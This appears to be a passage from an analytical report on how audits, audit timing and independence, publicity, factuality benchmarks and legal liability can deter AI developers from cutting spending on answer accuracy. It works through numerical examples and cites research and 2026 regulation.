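A careful developer loses much less money to bad luck with audits than with departing customers. Departures just frequent enough to deter skimping cost the careful developer in the example about 10 million dollars a month, 15 times as much as the audits in the first row. The difference matters most when margins are thin. At a margin of 1.50 dollars, no rate of departures over false answers could deter skimping. If customers instead ignored individual errors but all left after a failed audit, a yearly audit would be enough, provided subscribers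 never left for other reasons. If 4.8 percent of them left every month, as OpenAI's established subscribers do, audits would be needed about every five months.

So many customers are unlikely to leave. Armour and colleagues measured a 2.31 percent loss of market value when British firms had harmed their own customers. The same percentage loss would cost the developer in the example 185 million dollars, slightly more than the 160 million needed to deter skimping with yearly audits. But at 4.8 percent churn the subscribers are worth only about 1.56 billion dollars, and 2.31 percent of that is 36 million. That loss would deter skimping only with four or five audits a year.

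### Adding customers' own detection

A developer that skimps risks both a failed audit and the loss of customers who catch its errors. The two risks add up, so neither has to deter skimping alone. The condition becomes

*NδnΔhsV* + *a*(*P* − *F*)*L* ≥ *cN*,

where the first term is the cost of the extra departures from the threshold calculation.

Suppose subscribers detect 1.6 percent of false answers, the low estimate for everyday questions, and one in ten of those who detect an error leaves. At 4.8 percent churn, a month of skimping then costs the developer about 45 cents per subscriber in lost subscriptions, or 4.5 million dollars in total. Audits have to make up only the other 5.5 million, so the loss a failed yearly audit must cause falls from 160 million to 88 million dollars.

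Audits may also lead customers to check less themselves, since a subscriber who knows that the developer has passed an audit has less reason to look things up. If subscribers detected half as many errors as a result, departures would cost the developer only 2.3 million dollars a month, and the loss from a failed audit would have to rise to 123 million. The audit would still add more deterrence than it removed, but a weak audit that customers trusted too much could reduce deterrence overall.

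Audits can do the most good on subjects where customers detect the fewest errors. Suppose a developer cuts only the one cent per dollar it spends on checking health answers. Its overall error rate rises from 2 to 2.02 percent, which no practical audit of all its answers could detect, since a random sample of 390 would include only about four health answers. If the auditor instead draws 390 answers about health, the error rate in the sample doubles from 2 to 4 percent and the audit has its full power. The cut saves 100,000 dollars a month, so a loss of 1.6 million dollars from a failed yearly audit would deter it.

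### When to audit

The 160 million dollar figure assumes that an audit is equally likely every month, whatever has happened before. If the developer knows that the auditor will examine December's answers, it can skimp for the other eleven months and save 110 million dollars at no risk. Choosing a random month in each calendar year isn't much better, because after an audit in March, for example, the developer can skimp safely until January.

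Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied when an inspector should come if inspections are costly and their results are public. They built on Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, in which quality lasts for a while and a firm's profit rises with its reputation. An inspection reveals the firm's true quality to everyone. The firm always invests in quality if, at every moment, the next inspection is likely enough to come soon. If *T* is the waiting time until that inspection, this means

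E[*e*<sup>−(*r* + *λ*)*T*</sup>] ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

Here *r* is the interest rate, *λ* is the rate at which old quality becomes obsolete, and *k* is the cost of investing relative to the profit from a perfect reputation. A distant inspection gives the firm only a weak incentive to invest, because the firm discounts the future and because the quality it pays for today may be obsolete by then.

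With scheduled inspections, the firm's incentive is weakest just after a visit. Visits must therefore be close enough together to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary the rest of the time. An inspector who is equally likely to come at any moment can keep the incentive just strong enough throughout, and so needs fewer visits. Varas and colleagues show that scheduled visits can be at most ln(1/*q*)/(*r* + *λ*) apart, and that random visits must come at a rate of (*r* + *λ*)*q*/(1 − *q*).

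The table applies these formulas to an AI developer, assuming an interest rate of 1 percent a month, reliability spending of 1 dollar per subscriber per month, and quality that becomes obsolete once a year on average.

| Monthly value of a perfect reputation, per subscriber | Longest gap between scheduled inspections | Average gap between random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 6 months | 8 months |
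| $5 | 16 months | 37 months |
| $10 | 23 months | 85 months |

These gaps between audits are too long for a real developer, because real audits sometimes miss skimping and many customers would stay after a bad result. The advantage of random timing doesn't depend on those details, and it is largest when reputation is valuable and inspections can therefore be rare.

Scheduled inspections are better than random ones when the inspector mainly wants information. Visiting a firm again soon after an inspection teaches the inspector little, since the firm's quality has probably not changed. Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can combine the two by leaving firms alone for a fixed period, then inspecting some immediately and the rest at random times. Their examples include random hygiene inspections of US restaurants and required aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. An airline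 that already wants its planes to be safe mostly needs to know about faults, and so does a developer whose own engineers depend on code its model writes.

AI audits have an advantage over restaurant inspections because a developer can keep a record of every answer, while a hygiene inspector can't examine last month's kitchen. On a date announced in advance, an auditor can choose one of the past twelve months at random and sample only that month's answers. Each month's answers then have the same one-in-twelve chance of determining the result.

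Sampling from the whole year at once would work less well. One month of skimping raises the year's error rate only from 2 to 2.17 percent, so the chance of failing the audit rises from 5 to about 9 percent. Deterring a single month of skimping would require a loss of about 265 million dollars instead of 160 million.

The auditor needs to know that the records are complete. It could collect some of the sample through ordinary subscriptions, bought without identifying itself, so that the developer can't delete or improve those answers undetected.

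### Whether to audit trusted developers less often

Inspectors tend to visit less often after a run of good results. Lukyanov (2025) offers an explanation in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*. In his model, one player sends information and another decides each period whether to trust it or pay to check it. Everyone sees whether a check took place, and a check always reveals the truth. Both players have reputations, because the sender may be a committed honest type and the receiver may be a type that always checks.

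The receiver stops checking once it is confident enough that the sender is honest. Inspections therefore become less frequent as the sender builds a good record, and discoveries of cheating cluster after bursts of inspection.

In a simple version, Lukyanov works out how often checks must come to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that deceiving brings a gain of *B* today, and that a truthful result protects a stream of future profits worth *B* every period, with a total value of *B*/(1 − *δ*). If *p* is the chance of a check, the sender is indifferent between honesty and deception when *B* = *δpB*/(1 − *δ*), which gives

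*p* = (1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a 1 percent chance of a check each month is enough to keep the sender truthful, or about one check every eight years. At 0.942, which also allows for OpenAI's established churn, the chance must be 6.1 percent, or about one check every 16 months. The formula is optimistic for AI because it assumes that checks are always accurate and that a sender who fails one loses everything.

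Lukyanov shows that, in the model, a period of probation in which the receiver checks every message can support the same behavior as the threat of ending the relationship. For an AI developer, a failed audit could lead to a year of monthly audits. This would be easier for a regulator or a large customer to carry out than a permanent ban.

Tapering audits saves money, but it is risky for AI. A developer with 10 million subscribers saves the same 10 million dollars by skimping in its tenth year as in its first, so the deterrence condition justifies fewer audits only if a trusted developer loses more when it fails one. Customers also check a trusted developer's answers less often, so both kinds of checking would decline together. The receiver in Lukyanov's model checks less because it decides each period whether another check is worth the cost, while the inspector in Varas and colleagues' model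 commits to a policy in advance. A law that fixes the frequency of audits can provide that commitment.

### Who pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can replace one that is too strict. Credit rating agencies faced a similar conflict of interest when bond issuers paid them. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from a two-year experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

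Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a private firm to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's license. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying an average of 24,000. At that price, many auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

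The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

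Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant met a pollution standard. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

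Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that paid them directly. So the difference can't be due to honest firms joining the new system and dishonest ones staying out.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Higher pay alone probably wasn't enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. An auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. The researchers also found evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus improved reporting in the second year.

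Reputation made the old system worse because the plants were the audit firms' customers, so a reputation for leniency brought a firm more business. AI auditors would have the same incentive if developers chose them. If an auditor reported half of all failures as passes, skimping would raise the chance of failing by 37.5 percentage points instead of 75, and the loss needed to deter it would double to 320 million dollars. If better incentives reduced the share of failures hidden by 80 percent, as in Gujarat, the auditor would hide one failure in ten and the required loss would be 178 million dollars.

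Most of Gujarat's changes would be easier to make in AI audits. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors at random. A second team could recheck a random 78 of the 390 answers without the first team knowing which. The recheck would also be more precise than in Gujarat because the text of an answer stays the same, while a plant's pollution could change between the two visits.

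### Publishing the results

A developer can't lose customers over an audit that nobody hears about. The clearest evidence that publicity deters misconduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers whose penalties were above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity, since penalties just above it led to publicity and those just below it usually did not.

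*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's penalty, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. Other research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. Reading about a neighbor's penalty therefore seems to have changed employers' behavior more than being inspected themselves. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

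The effect was weaker farther away, as Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy notes, but it reached well beyond three miles. Johnson (2022) estimated in a presentation that workplaces within 50 kilometers improved 75 percent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. An AI regulator shouldn't expect a multiple of 210, because that number depends on how many similar workplaces were near each offender, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A published failure might have a wider effect on the many small companies that build products on those models.

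Publicity worked only where someone could act on it. After a press release, employers improved in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. Individual AI subscribers resemble workers without a union, because each can cancel but has little effect alone. A hospital group that buys thousands of subscriptions, or an insurer that covers many law firms, could demand changes after a failed audit. A regulator would therefore do well to send audit results directly to such customers as well as to newspapers.

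Publicity could also help careful developers. An audit that names the companies that passed gives customers a reason to move to them instead of giving up on AI models.

How much detail to publish is a harder question. If the auditor publishes the number of false answers, journalists will rank developers by it, even though careful developers can get very different counts by chance. In a sample of 390 answers, a careful developer has five or fewer false answers about one time in five, and eleven or more about one time in six. Reporting only whether each developer passed would avoid rankings based on luck, but it would also hide real differences among those that passed and give them no credit for exceeding the standard. With a few thousand answers per developer, the auditor could publish error rates precise enough to compare.

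### What current rules require auditors to check

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to adopt outside audits, but for dangers other than false answers. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), similar laws in California and New York do not require audits. Starting January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

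The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's requirements on catastrophic risk, which include publishing a plan for managing such risks and keeping to it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Wrong advice about a drug would usually fall outside this definition, however many people followed it.

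The act's rules on independence would not have prevented the problems in Gujarat. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the rules don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. The act doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or for a second team to recheck their work.

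Its rules on publicity are stronger. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish the report and a summary on its website, though it may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. The auditor is entitled to see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. An auditor already there to examine safety procedures could sample a few hundred answers at little extra cost, but the act doesn't require this.

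In September 2026 President Trump signed a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). After officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by December 31 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

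The auditors' job is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That phrase could include dangerous medical answers, but it doesn't clearly cover ordinary factual errors. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, and those standards may determine what the auditors examine. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that disliked the results could narrow the audit or leave the accord.

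The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating factual accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate their systems are. For most of these systems, the provider assesses its own compliance instead of hiring an outside auditor. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about supplements generally falls outside the high-risk category.

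Artola Velasco and colleagues quote Article 74(13), which lets European authorities see a high-risk system's source code once they have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. Source code would not help much in a truthfulness audit, because the auditor needs the answers that customers received. Those answers are part of private conversations, so a law requiring such audits would also have to let the auditor read them, perhaps after the developer had removed names and other personal details.

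## Adding public benchmarks

No law requires developers to undergo truthfulness audits, but customers can already look up how their models scored on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark costs less than an audit because the same questions can be used for every model and software can grade the answers. Unlike an audit, whose questions the developer can't predict, a benchmark often includes questions the developer has already seen. The developer may also run the benchmark itself and announce the score.

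### What a public score adds

In the running example, a subscriber relying on the errors she happened to notice would need about ten years to become 99 percent sure that a developer was skimping. A test that catches every false answer provides as much evidence, on average, after about 580 questions. Everyone sees the result at once, whereas most people who find an error tell nobody.

A test score is also much less noisy than complaints. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and customers treat 30 or more false answers as a sign of skimping. A careful developer would reach 30 by bad luck about 2 percent of the time, and a skimping one would stay below 30 about 4 percent of the time. The ratio *b*/(*B* − *b*), which was 1 when subscribers left over individual errors, falls to 0.02, so a careful developer loses almost nothing to bad luck.

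Customers still have to act on the score. At OpenAI's established churn, a subscriber in the example is worth about 156 dollars. A test that exposed each month of skimping would deter it if at least 0.65 percent of all subscribers left because of the bad score. If only one subscriber in ten follows benchmark scores, about one in fifteen of those would have to leave.

These figures assume a fresh test every month. Developers mostly publish scores when they release a model, so a developer could save money by reducing the computing it spends on each answer after the release. The score also covers only the kinds of question in the test, and a model that answers history questions well may still give bad advice about supplements.

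### The main factuality tests

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Some of its reference answers were wrong, so Google researchers selected and corrected 1,000 of the questions for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Models have to answer from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1 percent right, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

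*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduces Google's FACTS suite, which tests how accurately models answer from memory, with web search, about images and from a document they receive. The overall score is the average accuracy on the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025 with 68.8 percent. By March 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 85.6 percent with search and 78.9 percent from memory, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

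The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so "I don't know" counts as zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. It answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12 percent wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Models have improved more than these scores suggest, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

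Some newer tests check longer work for false statements. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis also runs, AI agents complete 120 private legal tasks. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

The treatment of "I don't know" differs between tests, and so does the advantage of guessing. SimpleQA Verified's main score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right. If it gives *C* correct answers and *W* wrong ones and declines *D* questions, then

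F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + 2*W* + *D*).

A wrong answer adds twice as much to the F1 denominator as a declined question. A guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1.

| Test | "I don't know" counts as | A guess pays if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS | A wrong answer | Above 0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Half as bad as a wrong answer | Above 35%, at an F1 of 0.7 |
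| AA-Omniscience net score | Zero, while a wrong answer loses a point | Above 50% |

The choice of score can change which model ranks first. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 gave the most right answers in an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, 57 percent, but ranked third on net score with 20. So about 37 percent of its answers must have been wrong.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They compare models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where an unsure student should guess because a blank earns nothing. Developers select models and training methods partly by their scores, so these benchmarks encourage models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers,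 says hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

The remedy is an old one from exams, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

A model that is 60 percent sure of a fact about a supplement gains an average of 0.6 points by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty, and 0.2 points when the penalty is 1. With a penalty of 3, it loses an average of 0.6 points. Declining becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

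To encourage models to answer only when they are more than *t* sure, a test should set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). That is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for 75 percent.) A subscriber who gains a dollar from a right answer and loses five from a wrong one would want a penalty of 5, so that the model answers only when it is more than 83 percent sure.

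Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer a question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. The table gives the results, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

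| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with the method | Wrong, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 got 34 percent right with the method and had a net score of 14, so 20 percent of its answers were wrong.

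The method removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's false answers, but a leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would have scored it ten points lower. Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer, to each question. With the rule stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the models were told to always answer, and they used the second answer to pick the better of the two. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so declining every question would have scored higher.

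Customers rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so good behavior under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also ignores hedges, as in "probably 1837". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent, but 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. A user who distrusted only hedged answers would therefore still have accepted most of the wrong ones.

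A badly designed penalty can discourage even right answers. Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the firm's index of model intelligence, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and it declines or partly answers the other 9. If it answered one of those 9 correctly, its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would subtract 0.14 points.

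Models that know little can also get a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on an earlier version of the test.

### Training on the test and choosing the results

If a skimping developer's model has memorized the answers to half of a test's questions, it gets 2 percent wrong instead of 4, the same as a careful developer's model. The memorization may be accidental, because published questions spread across the web and end up in training data.

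Test makers can check whether developers train on public questions by keeping other questions secret and comparing the scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience differed by 0.2 points on average. This is weak evidence that nobody trains on the public part, because the comparison dates from the launch of the new version. The firm had just replaced the 600 questions it published with the first version, so developers had had little time to train on the new ones. A gap that appeared over the following months would be more informative.

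Developers can also run a test many times and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

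Chatbot Arena measures what people prefer, but the same trick would work on a factuality test. Suppose a skimping developer tests 27 versions, each with an error rate of 4 percent, and chance determines which questions each gets wrong. The best version would get about 2.8 percent wrong on a test of 1,000 questions and about 2.2 percent wrong on a test of 400, which is almost as low as a careful developer's model.

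The published score may also belong to a model that customers can't use. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the one it released. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Forlini mainly discusses OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The page first listed the model's hallucination rate on OpenAI's own test as 4.2 percent, then as 2 percent by that evening, and as 4.2 percent again a day later. OpenAI said it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the models' performance, and that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup. In the running example, a careful developer and a skimping one differ by only 2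 percentage points.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the test. With 100 questions, the two figures would differ by about two answers, which could easily be luck, but with 10,000 they would differ by 220, which chance can't explain. Other corrections went against OpenAI's interest, including two that raised Anthropic's scores on a health test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal, but that companies should report what changed when they revise a score.

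### Tests that differ from real use

A model's error rate on a benchmark differs from the error rate customers experience. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original SimpleQA questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, and about 60 percent of the answers are dates, people or numbers. The FACTS researchers started from questions that reflect what many users ask, but kept only those that were hard for models. They also required every answer to appear in Wikipedia and to stay true over time, which rules out questions about the pharmacy's opening hours.

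Hard questions compare models more efficiently because easy ones produce few errors. But the ranking may mislead customers whose model searches the web. Answering from memory, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4 percent of the FACTS questions right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6 percent, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. With web search, they scored 83.8 and 73.2 percent, which narrowed the gap from 46 points to 11. Part of the original gap may come from models declining to answer, which earns no credit in FACTS accuracy.

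The settings behind a published score can differ from those subscribers get, too. OpenAI's announcement gave each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, while most subscribers use whatever level the developer has chosen for them. On AA-Omniscience, the choice among the highest levels matters little. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, 65 and 64 at its top three.

### Effort moves to what the test measures

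Even an honest test can make a model's other answers worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 article on workers with several tasks. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores would spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test can't measure. If an employer needs work that nobody can measure, and it competes with measurable work for the worker's time, a fixed wage may be better than any bonus.

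Suppose a developer gives each subscriber 100 answers a month. Half are short facts, which a public test covers, and half are advice, which it doesn't. The developer spends 50 cents per subscriber on reducing errors in each, and both have an error rate of 2 percent. It then moves the 50 cents for advice to short facts. The extra money lowers the error rate on facts only to 1.5 percent, because the easiest errors are already gone, while the error rate on advice rises to 4 percent. The developer's error rate on the test falls by a quarter, but each subscriber now receives 2.75 false answers a month instead of 2. The additional errors are in advice, where subscribers are least likely to notice them.

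This happens only if the two kinds of work compete for the same money or staff. Removing false statements from training data, or teaching a model to recognize when it is guessing, may improve both kinds of answer, so that a test of one kind helps the other. Customers can't solve the problem by agreeing to ignore the score, as an employer could. A test maker can reduce it by covering both kinds of question or by keeping the next test's topics secret.

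### When few buyers understand the score

Even an accurate and complete test would fail if too few customers could interpret it. In Zhang and colleagues' model of two competing AI firms, a firm with the reliable model can pay for truthful certification, which increases the share of users who recognize its advantage. They call it a quality trap when both firms still sell the unreliable model even though total welfare would be higher if one of them sold the reliable model.

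This invented example follows their formulas. Two developers share a market of 20 million users, and each earns 10 million dollars a month from an unreliable model. Each user values reliability at 3 dollars a month, but the reliable model is slower, which reduces that value by 20 cents, and serving it costs the developer an extra 30 cents per user. One user in five can recognize reliability without certification.

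If one developer switches to the reliable model, its best plan is to buy enough certification to raise that share to 24.3 percent. Users then perceive an average advantage of 0.243 × 3 − 0.20, or 53 cents. The developer can charge slightly more and attract 54 percent of the market, and its profit after certification costs rises to 11.1 million dollars a month. It would therefore switch only if developing the reliable model cost less than 1.1 million dollars a month. The total benefit to everyone, before that cost, is about 26 million dollars a month.

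Suppose development costs 10 million dollars a month. Neither developer will switch to a reliable model on its own. If both had reliable models, neither would have an advantage, and each would earn 10 million dollars and spend all of it on development. Either could then earn 8.5 million by going back to the unreliable model. The only equilibrium is therefore that both sell the unreliable model. This holds for any development cost between about 1.5 million and 26 million dollars a month.

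A benchmark that ordinary people understood could end the trap by helping more users recognize reliability. If development cost $10 million, more than 55 percent of users would have to recognize reliability before certification. A minimum standard requiring both models to be reliable would also work in this example, and would leave everyone together $30 million a month better off than with two unreliable models. But Zhang and colleagues warn that such a standard would take fast, cheap models away from people who use them for brainstorming or other low-stakes work.

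The model is probably too pessimistic about customers who can't interpret a score, because it assumes they give reliability no weight. Many would follow a reviewer or a friend who understands the score, and employers choose for their staff. The model is too optimistic about certification, which it assumes is always truthful.

### Ratings that forget

A developer with a long record of good scores loses less from a bad one, which is why reputations eventually disappear in Cripps and colleagues' theorem.

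Mehmet Ekmekci showed in 2011 that a rating system can prevent this by hiding part of the past. In "Sustainable reputations with rating systems", buyers can't see a seller's history, but a central body sees all of it and announces one of a limited number of ratings each period. Ekmekci proved that if buyers think the seller might be a committed type, some rating system lets a patient seller earn nearly as much as it could by committing to its best policy, however long the game has lasted. Buyers never become certain about the seller, so its next result always matters. He also found that if there is no possible committed type, hiding information can't improve what the players achieve.

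The main choice for an AI benchmark is how many past results to include in the score. Suppose an independent tester asks a careful developer's model 400 new questions each month. The table shows how much the reported error rate rises if the developer skimps for one month, and how much it typically varies by chance.

| Score based on | Rise after one month of skimping | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|
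| Latest month | 2 points | 0.7 points |
| Last 12 months | 0.17 points | 0.2 points |
| Last 60 months | 0.03 points | 0.09 points |

A single month of skimping stands out only in the latest month's score. If a developer instead lets its error rate rise by 0.1 points and keeps it there, the change is too small to see in one month's score, but after five years it is slightly larger than the chance variation in the longest average. A tester could therefore display the latest score most prominently and use the long record to look for slow decline.

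Public benchmarks already drop much of the past record, because each new model gets a new score and test makers replace their questions. But web archives keep old scores, so benchmarks can't make customers forget them. Forlini used these archives to trace the changes to OpenAI's figures.

### Designing a benchmark and recognizing a failing one

A test meant to keep developers careful needs different rules from one meant to measure progress in research:

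1. Keep most of the questions secret, replace them regularly, and publish the retired ones so that outsiders can check the marking.
2. Have an independent tester run the test through ordinary subscriptions, at the default settings, on unannounced dates after the release as well as at launch.
3. Include easy questions in the proportion that customers ask them, and report health, law and other high-stakes subjects separately.
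4. Publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, and state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.
5. Make developers register every version before testing it, and publish all the results.

The first rule conflicts slightly with the second, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers sees every question the tester sends. The developer may not recognize the secret questions among millions of others, but a tester that reuses them for years risks that it will.

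A widening gap between scores on public and secret questions is the clearest sign that a benchmark is failing. If a model gets 12 percent of answers wrong on a test with 600 public and 2,400 secret questions, a gap of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance. Another sign is a score that keeps improving while random checks of real answers find as many errors as before, which suggests that the developer has shifted its effort to the test.

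Scores that bunch near the top are a third warning, because the test can no longer separate careful developers from the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to master tests meant to stay difficult for years. Customers should also be suspicious when a developer stops reporting a test it used to do well on, or reports a new one that only it can run.

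## Adding legal liability

A bad audit or benchmark result costs a developer money only if somebody acts on it. Even if customers ignore it, courts and regulators can make the developer pay for the harm its false answers cause or for misleading claims about its reliability.

### What a penalty can do that lost customers can't

Legal penalties can protect people who can't put pressure on a developer by canceling a subscription. Wolf River Electric, the contractor that could do Google little harm by taking its business elsewhere, sued the company in March 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

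Penalties can also work when rents are small. At a margin of 1.50 dollars, a subscriber in the running example is worth too little for any rate of departures to deter skimping, but a court can award more in damages than she would ever have paid. If the developer expected to pay 50 cents in damages for each false answer, the two extra false answers per subscriber would cost it a dollar a month, which is what it saves by skimping.

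A careful developer would have to pay too, because it gives each subscriber two false answers a month. It would owe a dollar for them, twice its rent of 50 cents, so it would have to raise its price. Its rivals would owe the same amount, so it would lose fewer customers than if it alone raised its price.

This cost arises under strict liability, where the victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software and AI systems, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took too little care, but the court would have to decide whether an error came from carelessness or bad luck, which is the same problem the auditor faces.

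Liability can deter an impatient developer if its impatience comes from churn, because a subscriber can still sue over last month's advice after she has canceled. A developer that may run out of money is harder to deter, because it may not exist when the judgment comes. A dollar of damages paid four years after the false answer counts for 62 cents at a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and for 9 cents at 0.95.

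### How large the penalty must be

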